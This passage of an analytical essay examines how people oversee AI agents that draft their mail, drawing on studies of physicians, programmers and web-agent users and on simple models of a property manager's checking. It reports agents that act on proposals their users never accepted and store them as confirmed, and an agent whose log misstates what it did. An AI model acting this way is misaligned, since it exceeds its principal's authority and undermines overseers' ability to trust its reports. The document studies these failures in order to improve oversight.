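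The increases in subtle errors amount to only one or two drafts each, so they could easily be due to chance. The checker was also unreliable, matching a physician's labels exactly for only half of the 100 drafts the physician reviewed. The labels describe the drafts as the model wrote them, but clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending.

People can be very good at correcting text when the errors are easy to notice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which helps the reviewer notice it. Omissions, like the missing extension in Friday's notice, may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper.

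### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians correct drafted replies in a 2025 experiment published in npj Digital Medicine. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

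In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five flagged a child's emergency.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing anything. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each draft and still left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it. The manager could add a friendly opening line to the notice for flat 12 without thinking about the date.

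The physicians had what they needed to catch most of these errors. They might not have known the latest vaccination advice, but primary care physicians know the signs of a blood clot, and they could read the patient's message. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Earlier researchers found the same complacency in people monitoring a flight simulation. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

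The experiment had only four faulty drafts, and all the physicians worked with drafts. Some physicians might also have missed the blood clot if they had written their own replies at the end of a long day. The results therefore show how often the physicians missed errors in drafts, but not how many errors they would have made without drafts.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In real clinics, doctors and nurses don't use most of the drafts that AI writes for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies and found that clinicians in pilot projects used no more than 20% of drafts on average. In one of these projects, the figure later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of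 drafted replies, also found low use and a nearly universal need for edits.

Later figures from New York are similar. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of their drafts over about ten months. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital system improved its instructions to the AI. The AI also drafted replies to every message, although 80% never received an answer, so the staff had many needless drafts to look at.

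In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital as they sent 919 replies. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but they usually kept less than a tenth of its text. Only about a quarter of all replies contained a substantial part of the draft. Clinicians who kept that much typically spent 53 seconds between opening the patient's message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. Those who used the draft then spent less time writing, so the total time was about the same (153 seconds against 157).

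Rejecting a draft removes any error in it, so clinicians at work are probably safer than the simulation alone would suggest. The extra time before they start writing also suggests that many of them read the drafts. But clinicians reject drafts for being too long, too vague or too sweet in tone as well as for being wrong, so the rates of use don't show how many errors remained in the replies they sent.

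These habits may not last either. Most of the pilots used GPT-4, and people will probably keep more of what current models write because it needs less repair. They would then see fewer errors but also have less reason to read closely. The manager's position also differs from the clinician's if her agent only asks her to approve. A clinician starts the reply either way, from the draft or from a blank page, but a manager who says no has to do a job she thought she had delegated.

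### Programmers and defects that passed the tests

Researchers can more easily measure whether people have caught an error in software, because they can run the finished program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, it wrote code that failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the failure. In the other two, it wrote code with a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a requirement in the written brief.

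In one task, for example, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted any refunds, but the code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. The participants could reread the brief, test and edit the code, and ask the agent questions. The researchers had also told them that the automatic check covered only basic functions.

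In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in a second round. About nine in ten did something beyond the compulsory check in both rounds, but in the second round more of them tested a requirement that mattered and understood what the result meant.

Much of the checking in this experiment could not have found the defect. Some people ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Participants' tests produced evidence that the code was wrong in only 35 of the 71 cases. Participants recognised the problem in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means. The manager could make the same mistake by asking her agent whether the notice was correct, because the agent would probably compare it with the ledger again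 and tell her that it was.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Time was a better indicator than confidence. People spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 on tasks where they caught it, though some of the extra time may have gone on repairing the code. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also a better indicator. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught.

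A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When they completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive, because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

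The experiments with secretly altered word lists did not establish how long people stay alert after catching an error. If this alertness fades quickly, a manager who catches a bad notice on Monday may read Tuesday's closely, find it correct, and approve Wednesday's without reading it carefully.

The error in Friday's notice is more like a silent defect than like a misspelt medicine, because the code with silent defects also looked fine and the fact that would reveal the problem was in another document. But the programmers knew that the brief existed and applied to the code in front of them, while nothing reminds the manager of Tuesday's message. If she did find the message, though, she would only need to compare two dates, which is much easier than working out what a piece of code does.

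### Assumptions the agent doesn't mention

People sometimes miss a context-dependent error even when they know the relevant fact. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a record of its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets.

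Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised the subject and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

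The others all knew which state they lived in, but they missed this because the answer gave them no reason to think about it. Similarly, the manager could remember the extension on Friday and still approve the notice if she didn't consider what the agent had assumed about the due date.

In another task, the agent ordered food from a restaurant. Its log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

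The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they had a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A notice that correctly quotes the ledger and the lease would give the same impression.

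For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant steps in the agent's record in a new interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary one for the other four. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. But they were only slightly more accurate, judging 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The study's averages imply that this gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With either interface, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

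They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks contributed, since the interface put a tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent was mistaken. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. But a tidier approval screen could plausibly make the manager more confident in her agent without helping her stop more bad notices.

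Asking people to look for assumptions themselves may work better than listing assumptions for them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI must have assumed at one step of its plan, while others had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed. Naming an assumption reduced reliance on faulty work the most, and it did not make the task feel harder. Yet people thought the other exercise was more helpful, so their impressions, like the programmers' confidence, were a poor guide.

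### Agreements the user never made

An agent can also be wrong about what its principal has agreed to. Suppose that in March the manager's agent suggests that it give ten extra days to any tenant who asks, without checking with her each time. She replies with a question about a broken lift and doesn't mention the suggestion. If the agent stores the suggestion as a standing instruction, Tuesday's extension is an error, because nobody with the authority to approve it did so.

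Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents avoid this mistake in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. They define grounding awareness as the ability to distinguish what someone has proposed from what both sides have accepted, and to act within the limits they agreed. In one of their examples, an assistant proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking the user each time. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the proposal, and ask first if the user ignored the proposal.

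The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios and set them in invented conversation histories covering several months. For the main test, they made pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted the proposal. An agent passed a pair if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one, so an agent that always acted or always asked would pass no pairs. The researchers tested four language models with six ways of storing the conversation, and the best combinations passed only 23% of pairs. Agents that had the entire conversation available passed between 3% and 14%.

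The agents failed for several reasons. Some memory systems never stored whether the user had agreed, and others stored it but did not retrieve it when the agent needed it. Agents often ignored the evidence even when they had it. They did much better when told explicitly which proposals the user had accepted. One model that reasoned before acting passed 16% of pairs with only the raw conversation and 73% when it was also given the status of each proposal.

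Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or as facts about the user. If the manager's agent did this, its log might list Tuesday's extension as following her own rule, and checking the log would mislead her. To find the error, she would have to go back to the conversation in March and notice that she had never answered. She might not think to do so, since people readily come to believe that a chatbot's idea was their own.

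As a remedy, the researchers also added a ledger showing who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied, along with a check before any action with real consequences. With one of the memory systems, these changes cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for one model and from 44% to 8% for another. The agents still passed only 36% and 51% of the matched pairs.

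All the actions in these tests were simulated, and most of the models were small and inexpensive, so the best current agents may do better. Real conversations are also less clear than the invented ones. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users gave no response to about 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted about 41% indirectly. An agent that treated every silence as a refusal would often be wrong and would ask its principal many questions. But an extra question is a smaller problem for the manager than the risk of being bound to a tenant because the agent wrongly assumed agreement.

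### Weak checking and its causes

None of these studies varied how much people had delegated beforehand. The physicians all received drafts for messages they had not handled before, and the programmers all used the agent on every task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied the interface, and Ghosh and colleagues varied the questions people had to answer before giving a verdict. The results show that people often check AI's work badly, but not that earlier delegation is the cause, since no study compared people who had delegated earlier work with similar people who had done it themselves.

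The programming experiment comes closest to answering this question. Participants who often gave agents long tasks in their own work were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. This counts slightly against the idea that a habit of delegating makes people careless. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and people who choose to use agents a lot may differ from those who don't in other ways. The comparison also concerns a general habit, whereas the manager delegated one exchange with one tenant and then had to check a notice that depended on it.

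Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This supports the idea that people who know more catch more errors, although skill in a programming language takes years to build and the manager needs to know only one date.

### The manager's chances on Friday

No study supplies figures for the manager's case, but a rough calculation can show which parts of it matter most. To catch the error, she has to open the notice, have the fact about the extension in mind and notice that the two conflict. She can have the fact either because she remembers it or because she has forgotten it and looks it up. Written out, this gives:

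chance of catching = opens the draft × has the fact × notices the conflict

has the fact = remembers + (1 − remembers) × looks it up

Every number in the table is an assumption. In the first row, the manager writes her own replies to tenants and the agent drafts only the notices. In the second row, the agent handles the replies as well. The third row is the same as the second, except that the screen shows Tuesday's promise beside the notice, so "looks it up" means she only has to read it.

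| | Opens the draft | Remembers | Looks it up if forgotten | Has the fact | Notices the conflict | Catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes her own replies | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Delegates the replies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Delegates, with the promise shown | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

In the second row, for example, the chance of having the fact is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the chance of catching the error is 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.8 = 0.15. Out of 100 bad notices, she would stop 59 if she wrote her own replies and 15 if she delegated them. Showing her the earlier promise would raise that 15 to 34.

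On these assumptions, she loses about as much by opening fewer notices as by knowing less. She would catch 27 errors in 100 if she delegated the replies but still opened nine notices in ten, and 33 if she wrote the replies but opened only half of the notices. Showing her the promise helps only with notices she opens, so even with a perfect display she would catch 40. To catch 59 again with the display in the third row, she would have to open about 86% of the notices.

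The figures for memory are the most doubtful. The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 is similar to the one Chen and Gero found between text people wrote alone and text they wrote with an ordinary chatbot, but they tested people within about an hour. In the word-list experiments, the average gap was only about ten points. If the manager remembered 60% of the promises she wrote and 50% of those her agent made, she would catch 46 of every 100 errors when she wrote her own replies and 22 when she delegated them. Most of that difference would come from how many notices she opened, because if she opened 90% in both cases, she would catch 46 and 40.

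The assumed chance of noticing the conflict is close to the programmers' rate, since they recognised 30 of the 35 defects that their own tests had exposed. The physicians corrected only about a third of the errors, although most of them must have had the relevant knowledge. If the manager noticed only 40% of conflicts, her three results would halve, to about 30, 7 and 17 errors caught in 100. She would still catch four times as many by writing her own replies, but she would miss most of the bad notices either way.

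The calculation also assumes that her memory doesn't affect which notices she opens. But a vague memory that flat 12 had asked for something might prompt her to open that flat's notice. If she chose notices she had some reason to doubt, she would catch more than 15 errors in 100 even after delegating.

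## When is it reasonable to know less about one's own correspondence?

The property manager would catch more bad notices if she read and answered all her own mail, but she would also spend much of her week on confirmations, thank-you notes and other messages that don't matter. That would leave her less time for the tenant who is three months behind or the solicitor's letter about a boundary. If an agent handles the routine mail and she reads the rest properly, she may know less about her correspondence as a whole but more about the parts that affect her business. Forgetting the routine messages can even help, since people who save one file tend to remember the next one better.

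Most email also needs no reply. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a large workplace experiment in which office workers without the AI tool opened about 164 messages a week and replied in 13.5 conversations. Some of the unanswered messages, such as notices that a meeting had moved, must have been worth reading, but people could probably have skipped many of the others without harm.

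### Two fewer hours a week

The full results of that experiment are the best evidence on how much time AI saves people on email. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. They gave a random half of the workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise threads, flag messages that needed an answer and draft replies. The 80% of these workers who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The average worker had spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment, so the saving was about a sixth.

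An earlier version of the paper put the saving at 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in more than half the weeks. Those people also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without any email, and they replied to about as many conversations as before. This supports the case for delegation, because a person needs unbroken time to think about a difficult letter.

The size of the saving depends on how the researchers measured time. They counted email in sessions, which ended only when someone had gone 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who opens one message every ten minutes may therefore seem to spend all morning on email, even if answering the same messages together would count as half an hour. In their report on the first 56 firms, Dillon and colleagues counted only the time people spent reading messages. By that measure, Copilot users saved about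 half an hour a week out of nearly three hours.

Copilot users opened about 24 fewer messages a week. Managers with access saved time mainly by opening fewer messages, and other staff by spending less time on each one. Dillon and colleagues think Copilot helped people choose what to read rather than making them inattentive, because users replied in nearly as many conversations and replied about 10% faster.

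But neither paper measured what workers knew. The researchers had records of when people opened and answered messages, but not of what the messages said or how good the replies were. Someone who skipped 24 messages might have missed nothing, read a summary instead, or overlooked a colleague's promise, and their reply rate would be the same in each case. If an agent answered every tenant within a minute, the property manager would have an excellent reply rate even if she knew nothing about the replies.

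Delegation could leave workers better informed about something important only if they also spent the saved time on it. Dillon and colleagues detected no shift in the tasks people did. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, but that workers took most of the saved time as leisure during the working day.

People may also overestimate how much time they save. In a laboratory experiment by Microsoft (2024), 147 freelancers did four tasks, including finding information in email. Those with Copilot finished 29% faster overall, with no clear difference in accuracy. They estimated that it had saved them 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12. The accuracy result is still encouraging for people who would rather look facts up than remember them, provided they know what to look for.

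### Executives and their assistants

Many executives know little about their routine mail because a human assistant handles it. For *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, Muller and Gruen (2005) interviewed 16 assistants who shared a senior manager's mailbox at a large technology company. Half said their manager received more than 100 messages on a typical day. The assistants sorted and answered mail, and prepared packets with the messages and documents the manager needed for each meeting.

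The assistants and their managers also had routines for keeping each other informed. Five assistants met their manager every day for what they called a "Mail Session", by telephone if the manager was travelling. Nine said that they and their manager copied each other on the mail they sent, although managers sometimes forgot. Four sorted new mail into folders by priority. One of these four had a folder for mail the manager had to act on and another for mail he would only want to know about.

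Four assistants wrote notes at the top of incoming messages. On a long invitation to give a talk, one assistant explained that the manager would be in Denver that week and ended the note "I've told them no". The manager could learn in a few seconds what the sender wanted, what the assistant had answered and why. With a similar note about flat 12, the property manager would learn about the extension without reading the exchange.

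Assistants have to decide what is worth the boss's attention. *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators* (Dabbish and Baker, 2003) describes how six highly regarded university assistants said they handled visitors and telephone calls. The assistants put family members and the university president through at once if they could, and assumed that close colleagues had important business. They asked students and strangers what they wanted, then weighed the answer against what the boss was doing. They had to learn partly from experience who mattered to each boss. Dabbish and Baker turned these answers into a set of decision rules, but had not yet compared the rules with what assistants did or what their bosses wanted.

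By these standards, a tenant asking for ten more days is a routine caller with a small request. A good human assistant might well grant it without telling the manager, and few people would call the manager careless for not knowing.

Some executives know nothing about part of their mail. Muller and Gruen describe a company that published email addresses for several of its executives, although a single clerical worker read everything sent to them. Most of the messages concerned jobs, company finances or product ideas, which other staff could handle better, so it was reasonable for the executives not to read them. But neither the clerical worker nor her manager tracked the messages she forwarded, so nobody could tell whether a particular sender had received an answer.

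These studies show that people can organise an office around an executive who doesn't read everything. They don't show how much the executives knew, because the researchers interviewed the assistants and did not test their bosses. Erickson and Danis, who studied assistants and the people they work for, said that researchers had given this kind of work almost no attention.

An AI agent also differs from a human assistant in ways that matter when the boss doesn't know something. A human assistant who gave flat 12 a ten-day extension on Tuesday would probably remember it when preparing Friday's notice, or at least feel uneasy about sending it. An agent may have Tuesday's exchange in its records and fail to use it, as many agents did in the experiments on what users had agreed to. A human assistant also learns things that never appear in the mail, for example by overhearing a telephone call.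 She could also lose her job and reputation by making promises she shouldn't.

In other respects, the agent has advantages over a secretary. It can keep a complete log and produce a summary at any time. It is also cheap enough for a landlord with a few dozen flats, who could never have afforded a secretary. Without the agent, her mail might go unanswered.

### Who decides when only one side has the information

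A manager who approves an agent's replies has the right to refuse them, but she doesn't necessarily control what they say. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their theory concerns people in organisations. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will do better to accept his proposal than to choose blindly. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

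Approving without checking can therefore be a sensible choice for someone who knows little. The theory also explains why she might choose to know little in the first place. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superior and subordinate each decide how much effort to put into finding out which of several projects is best. If she finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only he finds out, she accepts the one he recommends, which suits him best and may suit her less well. If neither does, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is:

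payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of finding out

E is the chance that she finds out, e is the chance that he does, and B is the value she gets from her preferred project. α is the share of B that she gets on average from his recommendation, so it is close to 1 when their interests agree.

But e depends on E. The more often she investigates, the more often she will ignore his work, so he has less reason to do any. Suppose B is $100 and α is 0.8. If she finds out half the time, and he finds out 40% of the time because he expects to be overruled, her payoff before costs is $50 + $16 = $66. If she finds out 20% of the time and he responds by finding out 90% of the time, her payoff is $20 + $57.60 = $77.60. She gains by knowing less, even before counting the time she saves. But if α is 0.4, the payoffs are $58 and $48.80, and she should keep investigating.

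These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off between control and initiative. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior should take on slightly more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because her overload convinces the subordinates that she won't interfere. They conclude that superiors are more likely to delegate a decision when it matters little to them or when they can trust the subordinate with it.

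The part about real authority also applies to an AI agent. If the agent has read the thread and the manager hasn't, the agent largely determines what goes out, whichever approval setting she has chosen. The part about initiative mostly doesn't apply, because there is no obvious reason why an agent would work less hard on tenants' letters if she read more of them. Making it ask permission at every step could make it less useful, but reading its messages afterwards wouldn't. So one of the better reasons for a boss to stay ignorant is much weaker when the subordinate is an AI agent.

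Initiative still matters for the people who work alongside an agent. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider a principal who can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person who won't get to decide has less reason to learn about the options. If the manager's junior colleague knows that the agent will decide every request to pay late, he may never learn which tenants are reliable.

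The model also assumes that a subordinate who has found out nothing will admit it, because a project chosen at random could turn out badly for him too. This makes accepting his recommendations fairly safe. The assumption fails for Friday's notice, which the agent recommended sending without taking the extension into account.

### A rule for deciding what to read

With an agent that doesn't need encouragement, the manager mainly has to decide whether reading a message is worth her time. A simple rule is to read it if:

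error rate × added chance of catching × loss > cost of reading

The added chance of catching an error is how much more likely she is to stop it if she reads the message than if she doesn't. The loss is what the error would cost if nobody stopped it. Suppose reading a message takes two minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, so reading it costs $1.00. The other figures below are also assumptions.

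| Message | Error rate | Added chance of catching | Loss | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | 1% | 0.6 | $200 | $1.20 |
| Routine reply from a more reliable agent | 0.2% | 0.6 | $200 | $0.24 |
| Routine reply, read in a hurry | 1% | 0.3 | $200 | $0.60 |
| Legal notice from a more reliable agent | 0.2% | 0.6 | $2,000 | $2.40 |

With the less reliable agent, careful reading just pays for itself. With the more reliable one, reading 1,000 routine replies would cost her $1,000 and prevent $240 of losses, so by this rule she should leave them unread. She should still read the legal notices, where a mistake costs ten times as much. If she skims each reply in two minutes and takes in half as much, even the less reliable agent's replies aren't worth skimming, though reading a few of them carefully might be better.

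The time she spends reading may be worth more than her hourly rate. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior's attention is scarce but that companies' usual measures of return don't include its value. If reading takes two minutes away from the boundary dispute on the day she has to answer the solicitor, those minutes could be worth far more than a dollar.

The loss may also be larger than she thinks, because part of it falls on other people. A bad notice might cost her $200 to correct and do the tenant much more harm in worry and wasted time. If she puts the total harm at $1,000, the gain from reading a reply by the more reliable agent rises from $0.24 to $1.20, and she should read it after all.

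The rule also treats each message as if nothing in it mattered later. The agent's reply to flat 12 on Tuesday may have been perfectly good, so reading it would not have prevented any error that day. Its value was that it could have helped her recognise the bad notice on Friday. A better rule adds this value to the gain:

error rate × added chance of catching × loss + value of what she learns > cost of reading

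Whether she should read her routine mail can depend on how much of it she will remember. Suppose that 2% of routine exchanges later lead the agent into an error that costs $200, and that having read the exchange makes her 20 percentage points more likely to catch the error. What she learns is then worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $200 = $0.80. Adding the $0.24 gives $1.04, which is just enough to make reading worthwhile. If she forgets most of what she reads and the improvement is only 10 points, the total is $0.64 and she should skip the message.

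Reading also helps her estimate the error rate she needs to apply the rule. If she catches 60% of the errors in the messages she reads, she would have to read about 500 without finding one to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%. At a dollar per message, that would cost $500. This could be worthwhile if the agent will handle thousands of similar replies, but she would learn little about unusual disputes, and the estimate could go out of date when the company behind the agent changes the model.

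## Which ways of delegating keep the principal informed?

A manager who leaves most of her routine mail to an agent can still arrange to learn about the parts that will matter later. To stop Friday's notice, she has to read something about the extension, remember it or look it up, and see that the notice contradicts it. Designers and researchers have proposed measures to help with each step, but they have tried few of them on correspondence. Those trials measured speed and quality rather than what people later knew.

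### Deciding the answer and leaving the wording to the agent

A principal can decide what a reply should say and let the agent write it. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called ResQ, which turns each request in an incoming email into a multiple-choice question. If a tenant asks for more time and also mentions a broken lock, the manager might get one question about the rent and another about the repair. Clicking a question highlights the passage it comes from. The manager picks an answer or types her own, and the AI writes a full reply that she can edit. The tool mainly helps with reading, because it shows her every request.

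In a controlled experiment held remotely, 12 people in Japan answered six emails with ResQ, six with an AI they instructed in their own words, and six without AI. With ResQ, they produced text fastest, reported the least effort and found the senders' requests easiest to understand. Other people rated the ResQ replies higher than those written without AI, but not clearly higher than those written with the other AI. The participants also felt least in control and least like the author when they used ResQ. One said he had hardly thought about the other person because he was only choosing options.

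Eight people then used ResQ on their own mail for five days. Five of them felt as much in control as before, and said this was because they checked the drafts carefully or changed words they wouldn't normally use. Miura and colleagues did not measure memory in either study, but one student said she found her emails easy to understand while answering them and hard to remember afterwards. When her professor asked what had happened with something they had written about, she sometimes couldn't recall it, which made her anxious.

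She might have forgotten those emails anyway, but her experience fits Chen and Gero's finding that a chatbot's questions helped people remember a text when they also had to write it themselves. ResQ asks questions but writes the reply itself, so it may help a manager answer everything a tenant asked without helping her remember her answers.

Another tool lets people answer inside the incoming message. The user taps a sentence in the email and either types a short response beneath it or accepts one of six suggestions. The AI can then turn these responses into a complete reply. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, tested the tool with 126 people on their own phones. The request stays on the screen while the user answers it, which should make it easier to connect the answer to the request.

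Each person answered three emails with the in-message tool, three with an AI that wrote the whole reply, and three without AI. Replies took an average of 2.95 minutes with the in-message tool, 2.03 with the full-reply AI and 3.20 without AI. The small saving from the in-message tool could be due to chance. Both AI designs roughly halved the rate of spelling and grammar errors. People felt less in control with either design than without AI, but only 4% preferred working without it. The rest split almost evenly between the two designs.

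The study also measured something close to context-dependent errors. Before each email, participants read a briefing with facts their reply should reflect, such as being unavailable on the date of a school reunion. The AI never saw the briefing. A key fact was missing from 13% of replies written by hand, 18% of those written with full AI replies and 23% of those written with the in-message tool. When participants let either AI write a full reply without telling it anything, 49% of the replies missed a key fact.

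The in-message tool did worst, even though its designers meant it to keep decisions with the user. For most of the sentences they tapped, people accepted a suggested answer, usually without typing anything first. They were choosing among answers an AI had written without knowing the facts. Zindulka and colleagues point out that paid participants have a reason to hurry and lose nothing by sending a poor reply, so people may accept suggestions less often in real life. The study also did not test memory.

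A manager using such a tool would therefore do better to let it suggest greetings and explanations but leave dates and sums blank. She would have to type "ten days" herself, which takes a few keystrokes but makes it harder to grant an extension without thinking about it.

### Taking some of the work back

A principal can also occasionally do some of the delegated work herself. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiments. For the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the automation's failures.

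One group then took over the automated task of watching the engines for ten minutes before giving it back. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The remaining participants left the task automated throughout. After the manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures during the rest of the experiment.

A later attempt did not confirm the benefit. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, gave 60 people a similar monitoring task. Returning to manual control halfway through had no significant effect compared with a group that had no such return. Mouloua worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

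Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that shifts work between people and machines. On average, this automation improved awareness and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (plausible range 0.05 to 0.55). But many of these systems took work away from people when they were busy, which is a different remedy from making them practise. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills long term.

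Johnson also found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when poor performance triggered the switch. People sometimes found this stressful, as if the system were correcting them. A manager might therefore accept a fixed routine, such as answering all tenants herself on Mondays, more readily than an agent that hands letters back whenever she misses an error.

Writing some replies would remind her what tenants ask for and how often a simple request turns out to be complicated. She would learn about flat 12's extension only if she happened to handle that letter. Suppose she writes one reply in five and, using the invented figures from the earlier calculation, remembers 80% of her own promises and 30% of the agent's. She would remember 40% overall and stop about 18 bad notices in 100, compared with 15 if she delegated every reply. If the practice also made her more alert, so that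 she opened 70% of the notices instead of 50%, she would stop about 26. Most of any benefit would therefore come from the extra attention, but the two simulations gave conflicting results on that effect.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, warns that repeatedly switching control between person and machine is a problematic long-term strategy because each switch burdens the person. A manager who takes over halfway through an exchange has to read everything the agent has already said. She could avoid much of this reading by taking back whole conversations, for example by handling all the mail from five tenants for a month.

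### Answering before seeing the draft

People tend to agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Researchers have therefore tried techniques called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared such techniques with simply showing an AI's recommendation and an explanation. One technique made people commit to their own decision before they saw the AI's. The study recruited 200 people online, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

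The forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. But according to Ghosh and colleagues, people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The benefits also varied widely between people and were largest for those who enjoy thinking hard.

The technique does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People who delegate their mail because they hate checking it may be among those the technique helps least.

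Requiring the property manager to make a judgement mainly helps her notice a gap in what she knows, and how well it does this depends largely on the question. If the question is whether to send flat 12 an overdue notice, she may remember that the tenant usually pays late and say yes. If she has to enter the date flat 12's rent is due, she is more likely to remember the extension or look for it, though she could still type the date in the lease without checking.

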